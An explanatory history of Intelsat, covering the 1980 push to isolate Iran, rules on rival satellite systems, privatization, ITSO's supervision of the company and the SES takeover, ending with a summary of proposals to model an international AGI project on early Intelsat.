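They wanted to go further through Intelsat itself. Unless they found overriding technical reasons not to, they would call for an extraordinary meeting within thirty days to consider barring Iran from the system. They doubted they could win a two-thirds vote but thought the attempt would show their determination to isolate Iran. President Carter approved the recommendation.

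Carter was more cautious in public. On 17 April, he said he was "prepared to initiate consultations" with Intelsat's members if Iran did not respond constructively (Carter 1980, *The President's News Conference*). He pointed out that the UN Charter recognized interrupting communications as a legitimate sanction. But the Charter gives the Security Council, not individual governments, the power to call for it.

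Intelsat had 103 members at the time, according to a news report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. If every member had voted, the United States would have needed 69 votes to expel Iran, and 35 members could have blocked the expulsion. Unless the Board requested an extraordinary meeting, the United States would also have needed at least 34 other members to support a request for one.

The legal case was also weak. Iran's treatment of the hostages violated diplomatic law, but the Assembly could expel a member only for breaking its obligations under the Intelsat treaty. The United States could have cited Article XIV, which required members to exercise their rights in keeping with the treaty's preamble, including its aim of contributing to "world peace and understanding". But expelling a member for conduct unrelated to satellites would have given many other governments reason to worry about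 their own membership.

Iran remained a member. It is unclear whether the United States ever formally asked Intelsat to exclude it, or whether any other member reduced its satellite traffic with Iran.

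## Rival systems and the privatization of 2001

Intelsat could offer every country the same price only while enough traffic stayed on its satellites. If members moved their busiest routes elsewhere, the remaining users would have to cover most of the fleet's cost. The 1971 treaty therefore required members to consult Intelsat before using a competing international satellite system. But the rule did not cover undersea cables, and from 1984 the United States supported private competitors. In 1999 Intelsat announced that it would become a private company.

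### One system or several

From the start, the Europeans wanted the right to build their own satellites. Schwartz's *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit* (1986) recounts that in 1964 they proposed letting any member set up an additional system if its national interest required one. The United States insisted on a single global system, and the talks stalled. To get past the issue, the negotiators endorsed a single system in the preamble and left the question of additional systems open for the later renegotiation. They also gave verbal assurances that members would use only satellites established under Intelsat.

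The technical argument for a single system soon weakened. In 1964 the system might still have consisted of 20 to 50 satellites in lower orbits, which would have needed money and earth stations from many countries. Early Bird's success in 1965 showed that three geostationary satellites could cover the world, so a group of neighbouring countries could serve itself with one or two. American officials then relied more on economics, because they considered satellite communication a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several. They weakened their own case when they proposed separate satellites for communications within the United States.

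The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* kept the single system as an aim in its preamble but allowed exceptions in Article XIV. A member had to consult Intelsat before it built, bought or used other satellites, and the questions covered in the consultation depended on what the satellites were for.

| Purpose of the other satellites | What Intelsat examined | Who issued the findings |
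|---|---|---|
| Domestic public services | Technical compatibility | Board of Governors |
| International public services | Technical compatibility, "significant economic harm", effect on direct links through Intelsat | Assembly of Parties |
| Specialized services | Technical compatibility | Assembly of Parties |
| National security only | Nothing | No one |

Intelsat had six months to issue its findings, which were only recommendations, but a government could choose to enforce them. The State Department had done so when it tied European launches to Intelsat's vote, and the FCC later made its licences for private international satellites conditional on a favourable finding.

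### How much harm was significant

The treaty did not define "significant economic harm". The negotiators chose "significant" as a compromise between "substantial" and "any", according to a 1985 FCC order reproduced by JAXA, the Japanese space agency.

Under a procedure the Board adopted in 1977, a member planning a new system had to describe its services, coverage, users and expected traffic. Intelsat then compared its own costs and charges with and without that traffic. Suppose Intelsat expected to spread $40 million of costs over 10,000 circuits, and the new system would take 200 of them. The cost per circuit would rise from $4,000 to about $4,082, an increase of 2 per cent. Intelsat also considered the effect on its plans and on members' investment, but it never set a percentage at which harm became significant.

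It approved several regional systems in this way:

- **The European system**, which the organization Eutelsat ran for a group of European countries, would take little traffic from Intelsat. Intelsat reached the same conclusion when the Europeans expanded it.
- **Arabsat**, owned by a group of Arab countries, would also take little traffic.
- **Palapa**, an Indonesian system, would connect remote places in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand, where a connection through Intelsat would have been uneconomical.

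Intelsat made similar allowances for North American neighbours. It found that it would lose little traffic if the United States and Canada used domestic satellites for calls between them. It let Bermuda receive American television from another system partly because the island was small and had limited resources.

Intelsat also reviewed Algeria's use of Intersputnik, the rival system that the Soviet Union launched in 1971. Algeria had to consult Intelsat because it was a member, while the Soviet Union had not yet joined and had no such obligation. The expected loss of traffic was again small. Forethought describes Intersputnik as tiny compared with Intelsat. By 1996 Intersputnik was one of the few systems that could carry television across the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian Oceans, so limited coverage does not explain its small size, at least in later years.

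Judging systems case by case made each one easy to approve, but several small losses could add up to a large one. Members also had a reason to be lenient, because many had regional plans of their own. In 1985 Intelsat's Director General proposed a stricter test with a cap on lost traffic. It would also have treated systems covering short distances, such as 1,500 kilometres or less, as a special case, because satellites had less of a cost advantage over those distances. The Board discussed the plan that June but did not adopt it. The United States opposed fixed numerical limits, and by then it had private systems of its own that had to pass the test.

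### The American decision of 1984

Between March 1983 and May 1984, five American companies, including Pan American Satellite Corporation (PanAmSat), applied to the FCC to provide satellite links from the United States to Europe or Latin America. The 1962 Act had created COMSAT to take part in a single global system, but it also allowed additional systems if the national interest required them. On 28 November 1984, President Reagan determined that the national interest required additional systems.

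The United States had spent twenty years resisting Europe's wish for separate systems. Schwartz attributes its reversal to a change in priorities, from the system's effect on the whole world to the needs of its heaviest users. Equipment had also become cheaper and demand had grown, so private companies could now afford global systems, as Hecker (2005) explained in *Market Developments in the Global Satellite Services Industry*, testimony for the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditing agency of Congress.

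Reagan's government required the companies to consult Intelsat and barred them from connecting their satellites to the public telephone network. They could sell television links and private networks, for example between a bank's offices in New York and London, but the bank's employees could not use the private circuit to dial an ordinary London number.

The second condition protected most of Intelsat's American business. A forecast for 1988 put ordinary telephone service at 14,185 circuits, or 90 per cent of the voice circuits to the 18 countries it covered. To enforce the condition, the FCC required the companies to include it in every lease. Users who connected a private circuit to an office switchboard had to set the switchboard to block calls to the public network, and a company official had to certify this under oath.

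The FCC also gave its own definition of significant economic harm. Intelsat suffered no harm if it could still pay its members the full return they could expect on comparable investments. A return below that level counted as some harm, but the harm was significant only if the return fell below what members could earn without risk.

This was a lenient test. In 1975 Intelsat's members earned $52.7 million on $354.2 million of capital. If a risk-free investment paid 8 per cent, they needed only $28.3 million to match it. With its costs unchanged, Intelsat could therefore have lost about $24 million a year in revenue, a fifth of the total, before the harm became significant.

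PanAmSat launched its first satellite in 1988. By 1996 it had four, with almost 200 standard-size transponders, according to GAO's *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996). Intelsat had 24 satellites and about 1,300 such transponders. Intelsat gradually relaxed its economic harm test, and in 1992 it decided that other companies could provide any service except basic telephony without causing significant harm. A State Department official told GAO that these changes resulted from American pressure. The United States planned to lift its remaining restrictions on telephone service by January 1997.

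### Cables took the telephone traffic

By then Intelsat had lost much of the telephone market to fibre-optic cables, which reached 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 in 1996. Cables could carry many calls cheaply between two points, without the echo and the delay of about half a second on calls through a geostationary satellite.

Article XIV applied only to satellites, so members could build cables without consulting Intelsat. Many of the national telephone companies that owned Intelsat also owned the cables. The FCC had given Intelsat some protection in 1971, when it required AT&T to use satellites and cables about equally across the Atlantic, but it dropped this policy in 1988. COMSAT put its own share of the international telephone market at about 34 per cent in 1987–88 and 25 per cent in 1996. Intelsat's telephone business was still growing, but much more slowly than the market.

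The restrictions on PanAmSat therefore protected Intelsat from the weaker competitor. They also pushed private satellite companies towards television, where cables were less of a threat because a satellite could send one signal to many places at once. Intelsat carried 80 per cent of transoceanic video to and from the United States in 1993 and slightly under half in 1996, according to the Brattle Group, a consultancy that had also worked for COMSAT. GAO cautioned that these figures counted only capacity in use and that Intelsat had more spare capacity than its rivals. News organizations still depended on Intelsat when they needed a link at short notice.

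### Why competition threatened the uniform price

Intelsat faced the most competition on busy routes, but it could not cut its price on those routes alone. In the earlier example, two satellites each cost $20 million a year, and customers rented 10,000 circuits over a busy ocean and 2,500 over a quiet one, all at $3,200 a year per circuit. Suppose a competitor offers circuits over the busy ocean for $2,500 a year.

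| Intelsat's response | Busy price | Quiet price | Revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its price and loses half its busy traffic | $3,200 | $3,200 | $24 million | Loses $16 million |
| Matches the competitor everywhere and keeps all its traffic | $2,500 | $2,500 | $31.25 million | Loses $8.75 million |
| Matches the competitor only on the busy route | $2,500 | $6,000 | $40 million | Covers its costs |

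The treaty did not let Intelsat cut prices only where it faced competition. Forethought argues that competition in rich countries forced Intelsat to lower its prices in poor countries too, where they would otherwise have been much higher, and that rich countries lost interest in supporting the organization as a result.

Intelsat's ownership rules made the problem worse. In the second response, members on the busy route save $7 million in charges, but they own 80 per cent of the system and bear $7 million of its loss, so their real cost is still $3,200 a circuit. They can pay less only by moving to the competitor. Because ownership follows use, moving also reduces their share of Intelsat's costs, and the members that stay have to make up the difference.

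The example exaggerates Intelsat's constraints. Intelsat could offer discounts for large orders and long contracts, which mostly benefited customers on busy routes. The size of the subsidy between routes was also uncertain, so it is unclear how much a competitor could gain by avoiding quiet routes.

### What each side complained about

Intelsat mainly complained that private companies would take only the profitable routes, a practice known as cream-skimming. It had to serve every region and keep spare capacity, while a competitor could choose its customers. The applications of 1983 and 1984 partly supported this complaint, because all five companies wanted to connect the United States with Europe or Latin America and none proposed a global system. However, PanAmSat started on busy routes and later built a system with nearly global coverage.

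COMSAT also complained that Intelsat's members took too long to agree, and that its general-purpose satellites did some jobs worse than competitors' specialized ones. The Alliance for Competitive International Satellite Services, which represented PanAmSat and other competitors, replied that Intelsat could move quickly when it wanted to. Intelsat had recently expected to arrange a contract for a television satellite in three months instead of the usual six to twelve.

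The competitors in effect accused Intelsat of being a cartel. National telephone companies owned it together and bought their satellite capacity from it, and many of them could keep its competitors out of their countries. According to FCC figures, 71 per cent of the Signatories were also the regulators who decided on matters such as licences and market access. Another 14 per cent were separate from the regulator but related to it. Satellite companies told GAO that some countries approved earth stations only if they used Intelsat, or charged very high fees for the smaller stations that private systems often used.

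Intelsat also had legal privileges. The treaty exempted it from national income tax and from customs duties on its satellites, although governments could tax the Signatories' earnings, as the United States did with COMSAT. The United States forwarded Intelsat's requests for orbital positions to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) within a day or two. The first two private companies to apply for international satellites in geostationary orbit waited more than five years on average for their FCC licences, although the FCC could forward their requests to the ITU before licensing them.

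In 1989 PanAmSat's predecessors sued COMSAT, alleging that it had worked with other Signatories through Intelsat to suppress competition. The courts held that COMSAT was immune when it acted as a Signatory, but let PanAmSat pursue claims about COMSAT's conduct as an ordinary carrier. A judge dismissed those claims in September 1996 for lack of evidence. The case did not settle whether Intelsat was a cartel, because COMSAT's immunity kept the central accusation from reaching trial.

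Competitors had better evidence that Intelsat could misuse the consultation process. Columbia Communications, a small American company, leased capacity on a NASA satellite and wanted to keep using it longer than planned. Intelsat intended to put its own satellite nearby and objected that the two would interfere. The FCC concluded in 1996 that Intelsat considered the orbital position "too valuable from a commercial standpoint" to give up, and gave Columbia temporary permission to continue. COMSAT denied that commercial value had played any part in the technical finding.

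### New Skies and the decision to privatize

In 1994 COMSAT proposed turning all of Intelsat into a commercial company, but few other members were interested. The United States then suggested a partial privatization. About half of the satellites would go to a new company, in which the Signatories' combined stake would eventually be limited to 20 per cent. Intelsat would keep the other half and focus on basic services. The competitors' alliance wanted at least two new companies, with each Signatory allowed to invest in only one. A government that wanted its own company to do business abroad might then have to let the other company operate at home.

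In 1998 Intelsat created a Dutch company, New Skies Satellites, and transferred some of its own satellites to it. The two then competed directly, while Intelsat kept its tax exemption and immunity.

The following year Intelsat announced that it would privatize the rest. According to GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), Intelsat's decision-makers believed that an organization of governments could not respond quickly enough to the market. Competition gave them a commercial reason to privatize, and the end of the Cold War had weakened the American political reason for keeping Intelsat as it was. Congress was also preparing to set conditions on Intelsat's access to the American market.

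### The ORBIT Act

President Clinton signed the *Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act*, known as the ORBIT Act, on 17 March 2000. In it, the US Congress listed the conditions that a privatized Intelsat had to meet and told the FCC to restrict Intelsat's American business if it did not meet them. Congress could not privatize Intelsat directly because Intelsat belonged to more than 140 countries.

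The main conditions were:

- Intelsat had to privatize by 1 April 2001 and lose its tax and legal privileges.
- The new company had to sell shares to the public by about October 2001, with a possible extension to the end of 2002, so that the former Signatories would own substantially less of it.
- Most of its directors had to be independent of the former Signatories.
- It had to be based in a country with effective competition laws and open satellite markets.
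- It could not merge with New Skies for eleven years.

Congress required the FCC to limit, deny or revoke permission for Intelsat's "non-core" services in the United States if it found that the privatization would harm competition there. These were all services except voice calls over the public telephone network and occasional television links, so they included private networks and long-term television leases. Congress also protected services that the US military, intelligence agencies and police needed.

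Intelsat had a reason to comply even before the deadline. Until Intelsat privatized, the FCC could not license it to offer satellite television directly to American homes or to use certain new frequency bands, and the United States had to oppose its requests for orbital positions for those services. These restrictions were serious because American users made up about a fifth of Intelsat's business, judging by COMSAT's ownership share.

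Congress could also put pressure on some of the other members. When an American made an international call, the American carrier paid the foreign one for completing it, often well above cost. The Act allowed the FCC to cap these payments for Intelsat members that were outside the World Trade Organization (WTO) and either blocked private satellite systems or did not support the kind of privatization Congress wanted. Poor countries that depended on this income had the most to lose.

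The Act ended the economic protection of Article XIV for the United States. American companies were to coordinate their satellites with Intelsat through the ITU, whose procedures covered interference but not lost revenue.

The European Commission warned in August 2000 that the Act might conflict with American WTO commitments and that Europe might bring a case. Europe never had to, because the FCC approved the privatization. *Shark Attack in Space*, a 2003 column in the trade publication Satellite Today, attributed the Act to "extreme xenophobia", although the Act also removed the legal immunity of COMSAT, an American company, and gave other American customers the right to buy capacity directly from Intelsat.

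### 18 July 2001

Intelsat's Assembly of Parties agreed in November 2000 that the United States would be the main country to register the company's orbital positions and frequencies with the ITU. In May 2001 the FCC found the privatization plan consistent with the ORBIT Act. The transfer took place on 18 July, three and a half months after the Act's deadline:

1. Intelsat transferred nearly all its assets and liabilities to Intelsat, Ltd., a new holding company in Bermuda. The satellites went to its American subsidiary, Intelsat LLC.
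2. Intelsat's ITU filings, which recorded its claims to orbital positions and frequencies, moved to the American register. The subsidiary's US licences took effect once the satellites and the filings had moved, as the FCC later confirmed.
3. Each Signatory exchanged its investment share for the same proportion of shares in the holding company. A Signatory with 2 per cent of Intelsat received 2 per cent of the shares that went to investors.
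4. Intelsat's member governments remained in a much smaller organization, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO), which would supervise the company's public service obligations. It kept some money and a few customer contracts that had not moved to the company.

The treaty amendments behind this change came into force only on 30 November 2004, more than three years after the satellites had changed hands.

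The exchange gave the former Signatories and their governments 86.1 per cent of the new company. COMSAT owned 21.8 per cent, India's Videsh Sanchar Nigam 5.4 and France Telecom 4.2. The list of owners had hardly changed, but Intelsat no longer adjusted their shares each year to match their use of the satellites. An owner that used little capacity could now gain from high prices, and a heavy user that sold its shares would no longer get back part of what it paid for capacity.

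Congress and the FCC kept postponing the public share sale that was supposed to dilute the former Signatories' ownership, and in October 2004 Congress allowed the company to meet the requirement in other ways. Private investors bought the company in January 2005. Satellite Today (2005) reported that by July 2005 Congress had also repealed the eleven-year ban on a merger with New Skies.

### Did competition improve?

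For its 2004 review, GAO interviewed five satellite companies and six academics and lawyers. All five companies and four of the experts said satellite operators had generally gained better access to foreign markets over the previous decade. Most of them credited WTO agreements and the privatization of national telephone companies. Only one company thought the ORBIT Act itself had helped. It said that once the Act had broken foreign telephone companies' ownership link with Intelsat, they were more willing to buy from its competitors.

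That explanation is doubtful for the years up to 2004, because former Signatories still owned 76.6 per cent of the company that May. Some competitors told GAO that these owners might still favour Intelsat, and that many customers would find it expensive to replace their equipment if they switched. But none of the five companies knew of any attempt by Intelsat to get exclusive access to a market.

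The interviews are weak evidence about prices. The US Commerce Department listed lower prices among the purposes of privatization, but GAO did not measure whether prices had fallen. In 1996, GAO had found that usable price and cost data were not generally available. Charges had been falling for decades before privatization, so a further fall after 2001 would not show that privatization caused it.

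### What developing countries asked for

Developing countries had worried since the first proposals that private companies would abandon places with little traffic. They wanted an organization of governments to remain responsible for worldwide service at non-discriminatory prices. Competitors replied that these countries could open their own markets to other satellite systems. But some countries had so little traffic that no other global operator wanted to serve them, and GAO found this was still true in 2004.

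These countries had some bargaining power because the treaty amendments needed two-thirds of the votes in the Assembly, where each state had one vote. Just over a third of the member states could therefore have blocked the amendments. These countries secured ITSO and two main commitments from the company. It had to maintain global connections and honour the connection guarantees Intelsat had made to lifeline customers. These were customers in countries that depended heavily on Intelsat and had low incomes or few telephone lines per person.

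They got less than the American proposal of 1996 would have given them, since that plan would have left about half of the satellites with an organization of governments. ITSO had no satellites to use if the company failed to provide a service. The ORBIT Act also barred any organization of governments like ITSO from owning shares in the company, and ITSO's staff could not sit on the company's board. ITSO therefore had to rely on the company's contractual promises and on the governments that licensed the company.

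## What became of the access guarantee after 2001

ITSO and the Intelsat company signed the Public Services Agreement on 18 July 2001, the day the company took over the satellites. The agreement replaced the old treaty's promise of access. Conny Kullman signed for both sides because he was still Director General of ITSO and already chief executive of the company. ITSO needed money and information from the company to supervise it, and from 2019 the company withheld much of both.

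### What the company promised

The agreement, much of which appears in ITSO's *Report of the Director General on the Amended Article XII (c)(ii)* (2018), gave the company three duties:

- maintain global coverage and connectivity, so that any country could connect with any other;
- serve its lifeline customers;
- provide non-discriminatory access to its satellites.

The company had to provide these services "on a commercial basis". A template that ITSO drafted in 2018 for use with other operators defines this phrase as following the industry's customary practice, and non-discriminatory access as a "fair and equal opportunity" to use the satellites. The 1971 treaty required equal prices, but neither of these definitions does, and private sellers normally give their largest customers a discount.

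Lifeline customers had separate contracts that protected their capacity and prices for a limited time. ITSO reviewed which customers qualified for these contracts. It could also advise on disputes between a customer and the company and try to settle them, but the customer had to bring any claim itself. According to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the last lifeline contracts expired in 2019.

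ITSO's Director General confirmed in October 2025 that the lifeline contract was "no longer in force". In ITSO's *DG Contribution on Updates to the Recommendations from the Working Group* (2025), she asked for "appropriate measures" to ensure the company kept serving lifeline customers. The company still has a general duty to serve them, but no lifeline contract fixes their price or reserves capacity for them.

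### Who could enforce the promises

| Promise | Who could enforce it | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The three duties | ITSO, through arbitration | An order to correct the breach, but no set fine |
| Lifeline contracts, until 2019 | The customer, through arbitration | Whatever the contract allowed |
| Conditions on using the common heritage | The US and British governments | Loss or refusal of permission to use the frequencies |

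If ITSO thought the company had broken the agreement, it first had to negotiate. It could demand to meet the managers within 30 days and the board at its next regular meeting. Either side could then go to arbitration in Washington, usually before a single arbitrator.

The arbitrator could order the company to correct a breach, but had to avoid "undue impairment of Intelsat's commercial flexibility". The company could choose, within reason, how to comply, but if it did too little, the arbitrator could issue further orders. The arbitrator could also order the company to hand over the reports it owed ITSO.

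Damages covered only financial losses suffered by ITSO or the company. If the company wrongly cut off a country, ITSO might lose nothing, and the country could not claim under the agreement because it had not signed. Before 2001, a member government could take Intelsat to arbitration itself and have a decision annulled.

### The common heritage

The common heritage consists of the orbital positions and radio frequencies that Intelsat's members had secured together. They are registered at the ITU under the names of the United States and Britain, which authorize the company to use them. To create this common heritage, the members had let Intelsat's system take priority over their own national and regional ones, according to ITSO's *Annual Report 2025* (2025).

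In 2006 ITSO asked the FCC to tie the company's American licences to its three duties and to bind any successor to them. It also wanted security in case of bankruptcy, such as a third-party guarantee or a legal claim on certain satellites. The State Department recommended two narrower conditions, which the FCC added to the licences in 2008. The company had to remain a signatory to the Public Services Agreement, and no successor could take over the licences without accepting the agreement's obligations. These conditions gave ITSO no claim on a satellite, and the company could meet the first one by remaining a signatory, even if it performed its duties badly.

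The British procedure relies partly on the company's own judgement. When the company and a foreign operator agree on how to keep their satellites from interfering with each other, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, asks the company to assess whether the deal would affect lifeline service and passes the answer to ITSO (Ofcom, 2026). Under the procedure that ITSO's members approved, ITSO has 30 days to raise concerns before the government notifies the ITU of a change, but the government makes the final decision.

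### Sanctions and Iranian television

After 2001 the United States could cut off a country without the two-thirds vote it had needed for Iran in 1980, because the company's duties were "subject to applicable national law". If a government's rules stopped the company from serving a country, the company could obey them but had to tell ITSO as soon as possible. ITSO's template for other operators also requires them to use their best efforts to limit the harm, as far as the law permits.

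Iran's state broadcaster lost satellite outlets in October 2012. In the best-known case, the European operator Eutelsat dropped Iranian channels because of European sanctions. That decision did not test ITSO's guarantee, because Eutelsat has its own agreement with a different intergovernmental body. The Intelsat company reportedly also dropped Iranian channels, because of American sanctions.

If so, the Public Services Agreement gave Iran little ground for complaint. It required the company to try to keep serving a customer during a non-commercial dispute, but that duty could not override American law. Removing one broadcaster's channels is also a much smaller step than cutting off a country. It is unclear whether Iran complained to ITSO. The case still shows how the guarantee had weakened, since a single government could now restrict access through its own sanctions law.

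### A supervisor without money

Private-equity firms bought Intelsat in 2005, and under their ownership it took over its old rival PanAmSat in 2006. Another private-equity firm, BC Partners, later bought control. These deals relied heavily on borrowed money, and the company ended up with much of the debt. It owed roughly $15 billion when it filed for bankruptcy in May 2020.

Money set aside before privatization funded ITSO for its first twelve years. After that, the company had to fund it every year with an amount negotiated "in good faith", with no minimum and a maximum of $1.8 million in 2013 dollars. Even the maximum was about 0.1 per cent of the company's 2024 revenue of $2.0 billion.

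ITSO and the company agreed on funding for 2013 to 2019, and then the company refused to pay. ITSO began arbitration in late 2019 over the money and the information it needed. The case stopped when the company entered Chapter 11, the US procedure that lets a bankrupt business keep operating while it reorganizes its debts. ITSO survived on short-term settlements and help from some of its members, whom it had still not repaid in May 2025.

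The arbitration never reached a final ruling, so it is unclear whether ITSO would have won. ITSO's *Contribution from the Director General on ToRs 1, 3 and 5* (2025) nevertheless claims that the bankruptcy prevented a final judgment in its favour.

ITSO would also struggle to pay for another case. The agreement gave it a fund of $500,000 for disputes and allowed one increase, to about $620,000. The company paid the increase only after ITSO began the 2019 arbitration, and it has no duty to refill the fund again. ITSO could recover its costs if it won, but it would first need money to bring the case.

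The company had also agreed in 2006 to report on its network plans, customers, revenue and quality of service. It later stopped providing all of this information. In its 2025 annual report, ITSO said it was "unable to assess" whether the company had fully met its duties.

The company had a better case on money than on information. ITSO admits that the wording on funding left room for negotiation, so the company could argue that it did not owe whatever budget ITSO's members approved. But the agreement required some funding every year, so this argument does not justify paying nothing. On information, the company could argue that the agreement required only "sufficient" reports and that commercial data can be sensitive. But in 2006 it had accepted a specific list of what to report, and ITSO has since suggested that the company could supply combined figures that do not identify individual countries.

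### Could a bankrupt company drop the agreement?

The company raised a more serious threat during its bankruptcy, when it asserted that the Public Services Agreement was an "executory contract", meaning one that both sides still have to perform. Under Section 365 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a bankrupt company can reject such a contract with the court's approval, but only as a whole.

Rejection would have released the company from its future duties. ITSO could have claimed damages, but only as an unsecured creditor, which has no right to any particular asset and often recovers only part of what it is owed. For example, if the court had valued ITSO's lost funding at $18 million and unsecured creditors had received 10 cents on the dollar, ITSO would have received $1.8 million. It would also have lost its power to supervise the company. Countries that relied on the satellites would have received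 nothing, because they had no rights under the agreement.

The company never carried out the threat. The conditions of its FCC licences required it to remain a signatory, which gave it a reason not to. In 2020, while bankrupt, the company asked the FCC to modify the conditions concerning ITSO, but they were still in force in 2025.

ITSO wants to establish that no bankrupt owner can reject the agreement. Its outside lawyer argues in *Análisis jurídico acerca de si el Acuerdo de Servicios Públicos* (2026) that the agreement is not executory, the kind of contract a bankrupt company can reject. Under a definition quoted by the US Justice Department, a contract is executory if both sides still have so much to do that a serious failure by either would excuse the other. The lawyer says the agreement doesn't meet this definition because ITSO would have to keep supervising the company even if the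 company broke its promises.

In its May 2025 paper, ITSO makes a simpler version of this argument, which is probably its best. It says it had already handed over the satellites and owed the company no further services, so only the company still had anything substantial to do.

The lawyer also argues that the agreement is not a commercial contract. Governments settled its terms, Kullman signed for both sides, and the ITSO treaty calls it a "legally binding instrument". The lawyer adds that the company gave ITSO nothing of value in return. That is hard to reconcile with the text, which says that the company's performance of its duties "is the consideration for the transfer" of Intelsat's assets. The agreement is also governed by District of Columbia law, like an ordinary American contract.

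No court has decided the question. ITSO's members can endorse their lawyer's analysis, but their endorsement would not bind an American bankruptcy judge. The kind of security ITSO requested in 2006 would have given it some protection even if it lost the legal argument.

### The 2017 amendment

ITSO's members had also tried to protect the common heritage by amending the treaty. Under ITU rules, an operator that leaves a registered frequency unused for too long can lose the right to it. The amendment applies if the company "waives" a frequency, uses it in a way the treaty does not allow, or declares bankruptcy. The United States and Britain may then authorize only operators that have signed a public services agreement with ITSO. ITSO's legal adviser explained in ITSO's *AP 41 WG Meeting 4 Final Report* (2026) that "waiving" a frequency means not using it.

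Members approved the amendment in March 2007, but it needed ratification by two-thirds of them and did not take effect until 16 January 2017. By then the company had lost the frequencies at one position over the Pacific, 178 degrees east. Four days before the amendment took effect, the United States asked the ITU to cancel the frequencies at another position, 177 degrees east.

The template agreement that ITSO drafted for new operators has stronger enforcement terms than its agreement with the Intelsat company, but it requires less coverage. ITSO could terminate the agreement, and the operator would then have 60 days to stop using the frequencies unless it went to arbitration. ITSO has no such power over the Intelsat company. A new operator, which might have only one satellite, would have to contribute to global coverage as far as possible but would not have to provide all of it.

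Even with the amendment, another operator must want the position, get a licence and have a satellite available before the ITU deadline. ITSO proposed the template in 2018 to save time in such cases, but in 2025 it was still planning to ask its members to adopt a version. ITSO also suggested letting other member governments offer substitute positions if the United States or Britain could not find a new operator.

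The 2020 bankruptcy was one of the three situations the amendment covered. On a plain reading, however, the company could keep its frequencies because it had already signed a public services agreement. The amendment did not require the company to pay ITSO or provide the missing information first.

### Did any country lose service?

ITSO complained in 2025 about money, information and orbital positions, but did not identify a country that had lost service because the company broke its promises. The FCC found in July 2025 that the company's sale would not affect its ability to meet its duties. The FCC did not check whether each country was getting the service it needed.

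The lost orbital positions also don't show whether any country lost its connection, because another satellite may cover the same area after the company gives up a frequency. ITSO has asked the American and British governments for reports that would distinguish these cases from real gaps in coverage.

A country could also have kept its connection but paid more after its lifeline contract ended, or gone without capacity it could no longer afford. ITSO would have needed price and customer data to detect this. No country is known to have lost service through a breach, but ITSO, which was responsible for finding breaches, lacked the information to look for them properly.

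Countries also have more alternatives than they did in 2001. Several other operators offer global coverage, and the FCC described strong competition from satellites in low orbit, such as Starlink's. But ITSO points out that none of these operators has made the same commitment to lifeline users. They can leave a market if it stops being profitable.

### SES takes over

In 2024 SES, a satellite operator based in Luxembourg, agreed to buy the Intelsat company for $3.1 billion. The FCC approved the purchase on 11 July 2025, and SES completed it on 17 July. (ITSO's annual report gives 13 July for the approval, but the order itself is dated 11 July.)

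ITSO did not oppose the sale. Its *Informe de la Directora General sobre la adquisición de Intelsat por SES* (2026) recounts that it told the FCC a commercially strong company was the best way to preserve the three duties. It also asked for a better approach to ITSO's own funding. The FCC replied that funding was a matter for the Public Services Agreement, under which disputes went to arbitration.

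The FCC made its approval conditional on a national security agreement between SES and the US government, and warned that any breach could be grounds for terminating the licences, but it left the conditions concerning ITSO unchanged. In October 2025 ITSO was still waiting for Britain to confirm that the new owner would be bound by the same duties.

It is also unclear how many satellites the access promise now covers. The FCC's order refers to access to "the Intelsat system", but ITSO (2026) promises access to "SES systems" in a brochure. When the companies applied for approval, Intelsat had 57 satellites in geostationary orbit, while SES had 43 there and 26 in medium orbit. ITSO's wording would extend the promise to those 69 SES satellites as well.

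Relations have improved under the new owner, SES. It signed a funding agreement with ITSO that runs to the end of the 2028 financial year, and ITSO's *AP 41 WG Meeting 5 Final Report* (2026) records that SES was paying on time and sometimes early. The two are still working out what information SES must provide.

In May 2025 ITSO wanted financial penalties for breaches of the Public Services Agreement, but by February 2026 its Director General was advising against seeking amendments yet. In ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre las posibles revisiones al Acuerdo* (2026), she wrote that the new relationship needed time to develop and that SES had no compelling reason to reopen the agreement, which had passed to it automatically. ITSO wants to act less as a supervisor and more as a partner. This may get it more money and information, but it also gives ITSO a reason not to press SES too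 hard.

The bankruptcy question could arise again, although SES appears financially stronger than the old Intelsat. SES had €6 billion of debt in September 2025, or 3.7 times its adjusted annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. It plans to reduce that ratio to 3 or below.

ITSO scheduled its next Assembly for 30 September to 2 October 2026 in Washington. The agenda included the SES funding agreement, possible changes to the Public Services Agreement and the template for other operators. On changes to the agreement with SES, the Director General asked members only to note that she would monitor the relationship and might seek amendments later. ITSO's *Tentative Working Agenda* (2026) lists approval of the record of decisions for the final afternoon, but it is unclear what the Assembly decided. Unless SES has since agreed to a guaranteed minimum, ITSO will have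 to negotiate its budget again when the current funding agreement ends in 2028.

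## The proposal to build advanced AI through an organization like Intelsat

Proposals for an "Intelsat for AI" look back to the organization's first years, not to the private company or to ITSO. Forethought concentrates on the period when the United States held a majority of the votes and COMSAT managed the satellites. Its March 2025 report suggests four things that a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could copy from early Intelsat:

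- **Few founders.** The United States would negotiate with a small group of allies and admit other countries later, perhaps with less access to the technology.
- **Interim terms.** The founders would start under temporary rules and leave their hardest disagreements for a second negotiation.
- **Weighted votes.** The United States would have the most votes but would need allied support for important decisions.
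- **Contracted development.** The organization would pay outside companies to build the technology, as Intelsat paid satellite manufacturers.

The report does not argue that governments should build AGI together, or that Intelsat is a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project. It also leaves membership, voting shares, the division of benefits and enforcement for others to work out.

In January 2026, Forethought published a design that fills in most of these details. Its author calls it work in progress, has no plans to continue the research, and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. They tentatively favour an international project but worry about bureaucracy, bad decisions and the concentration of power. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the core idea is to give other countries real influence over a few decisions and let the United States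 run the project day to day. Whether the design achieves this depends on its voting rules, which differ between the main text and the draft treaty in its appendix.

### The design of January 2026

The project would have nine founding states. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to producing advanced computer chips. Taiwan is even more important to chip production, but the proposal leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. Taiwan and China could both become members later.

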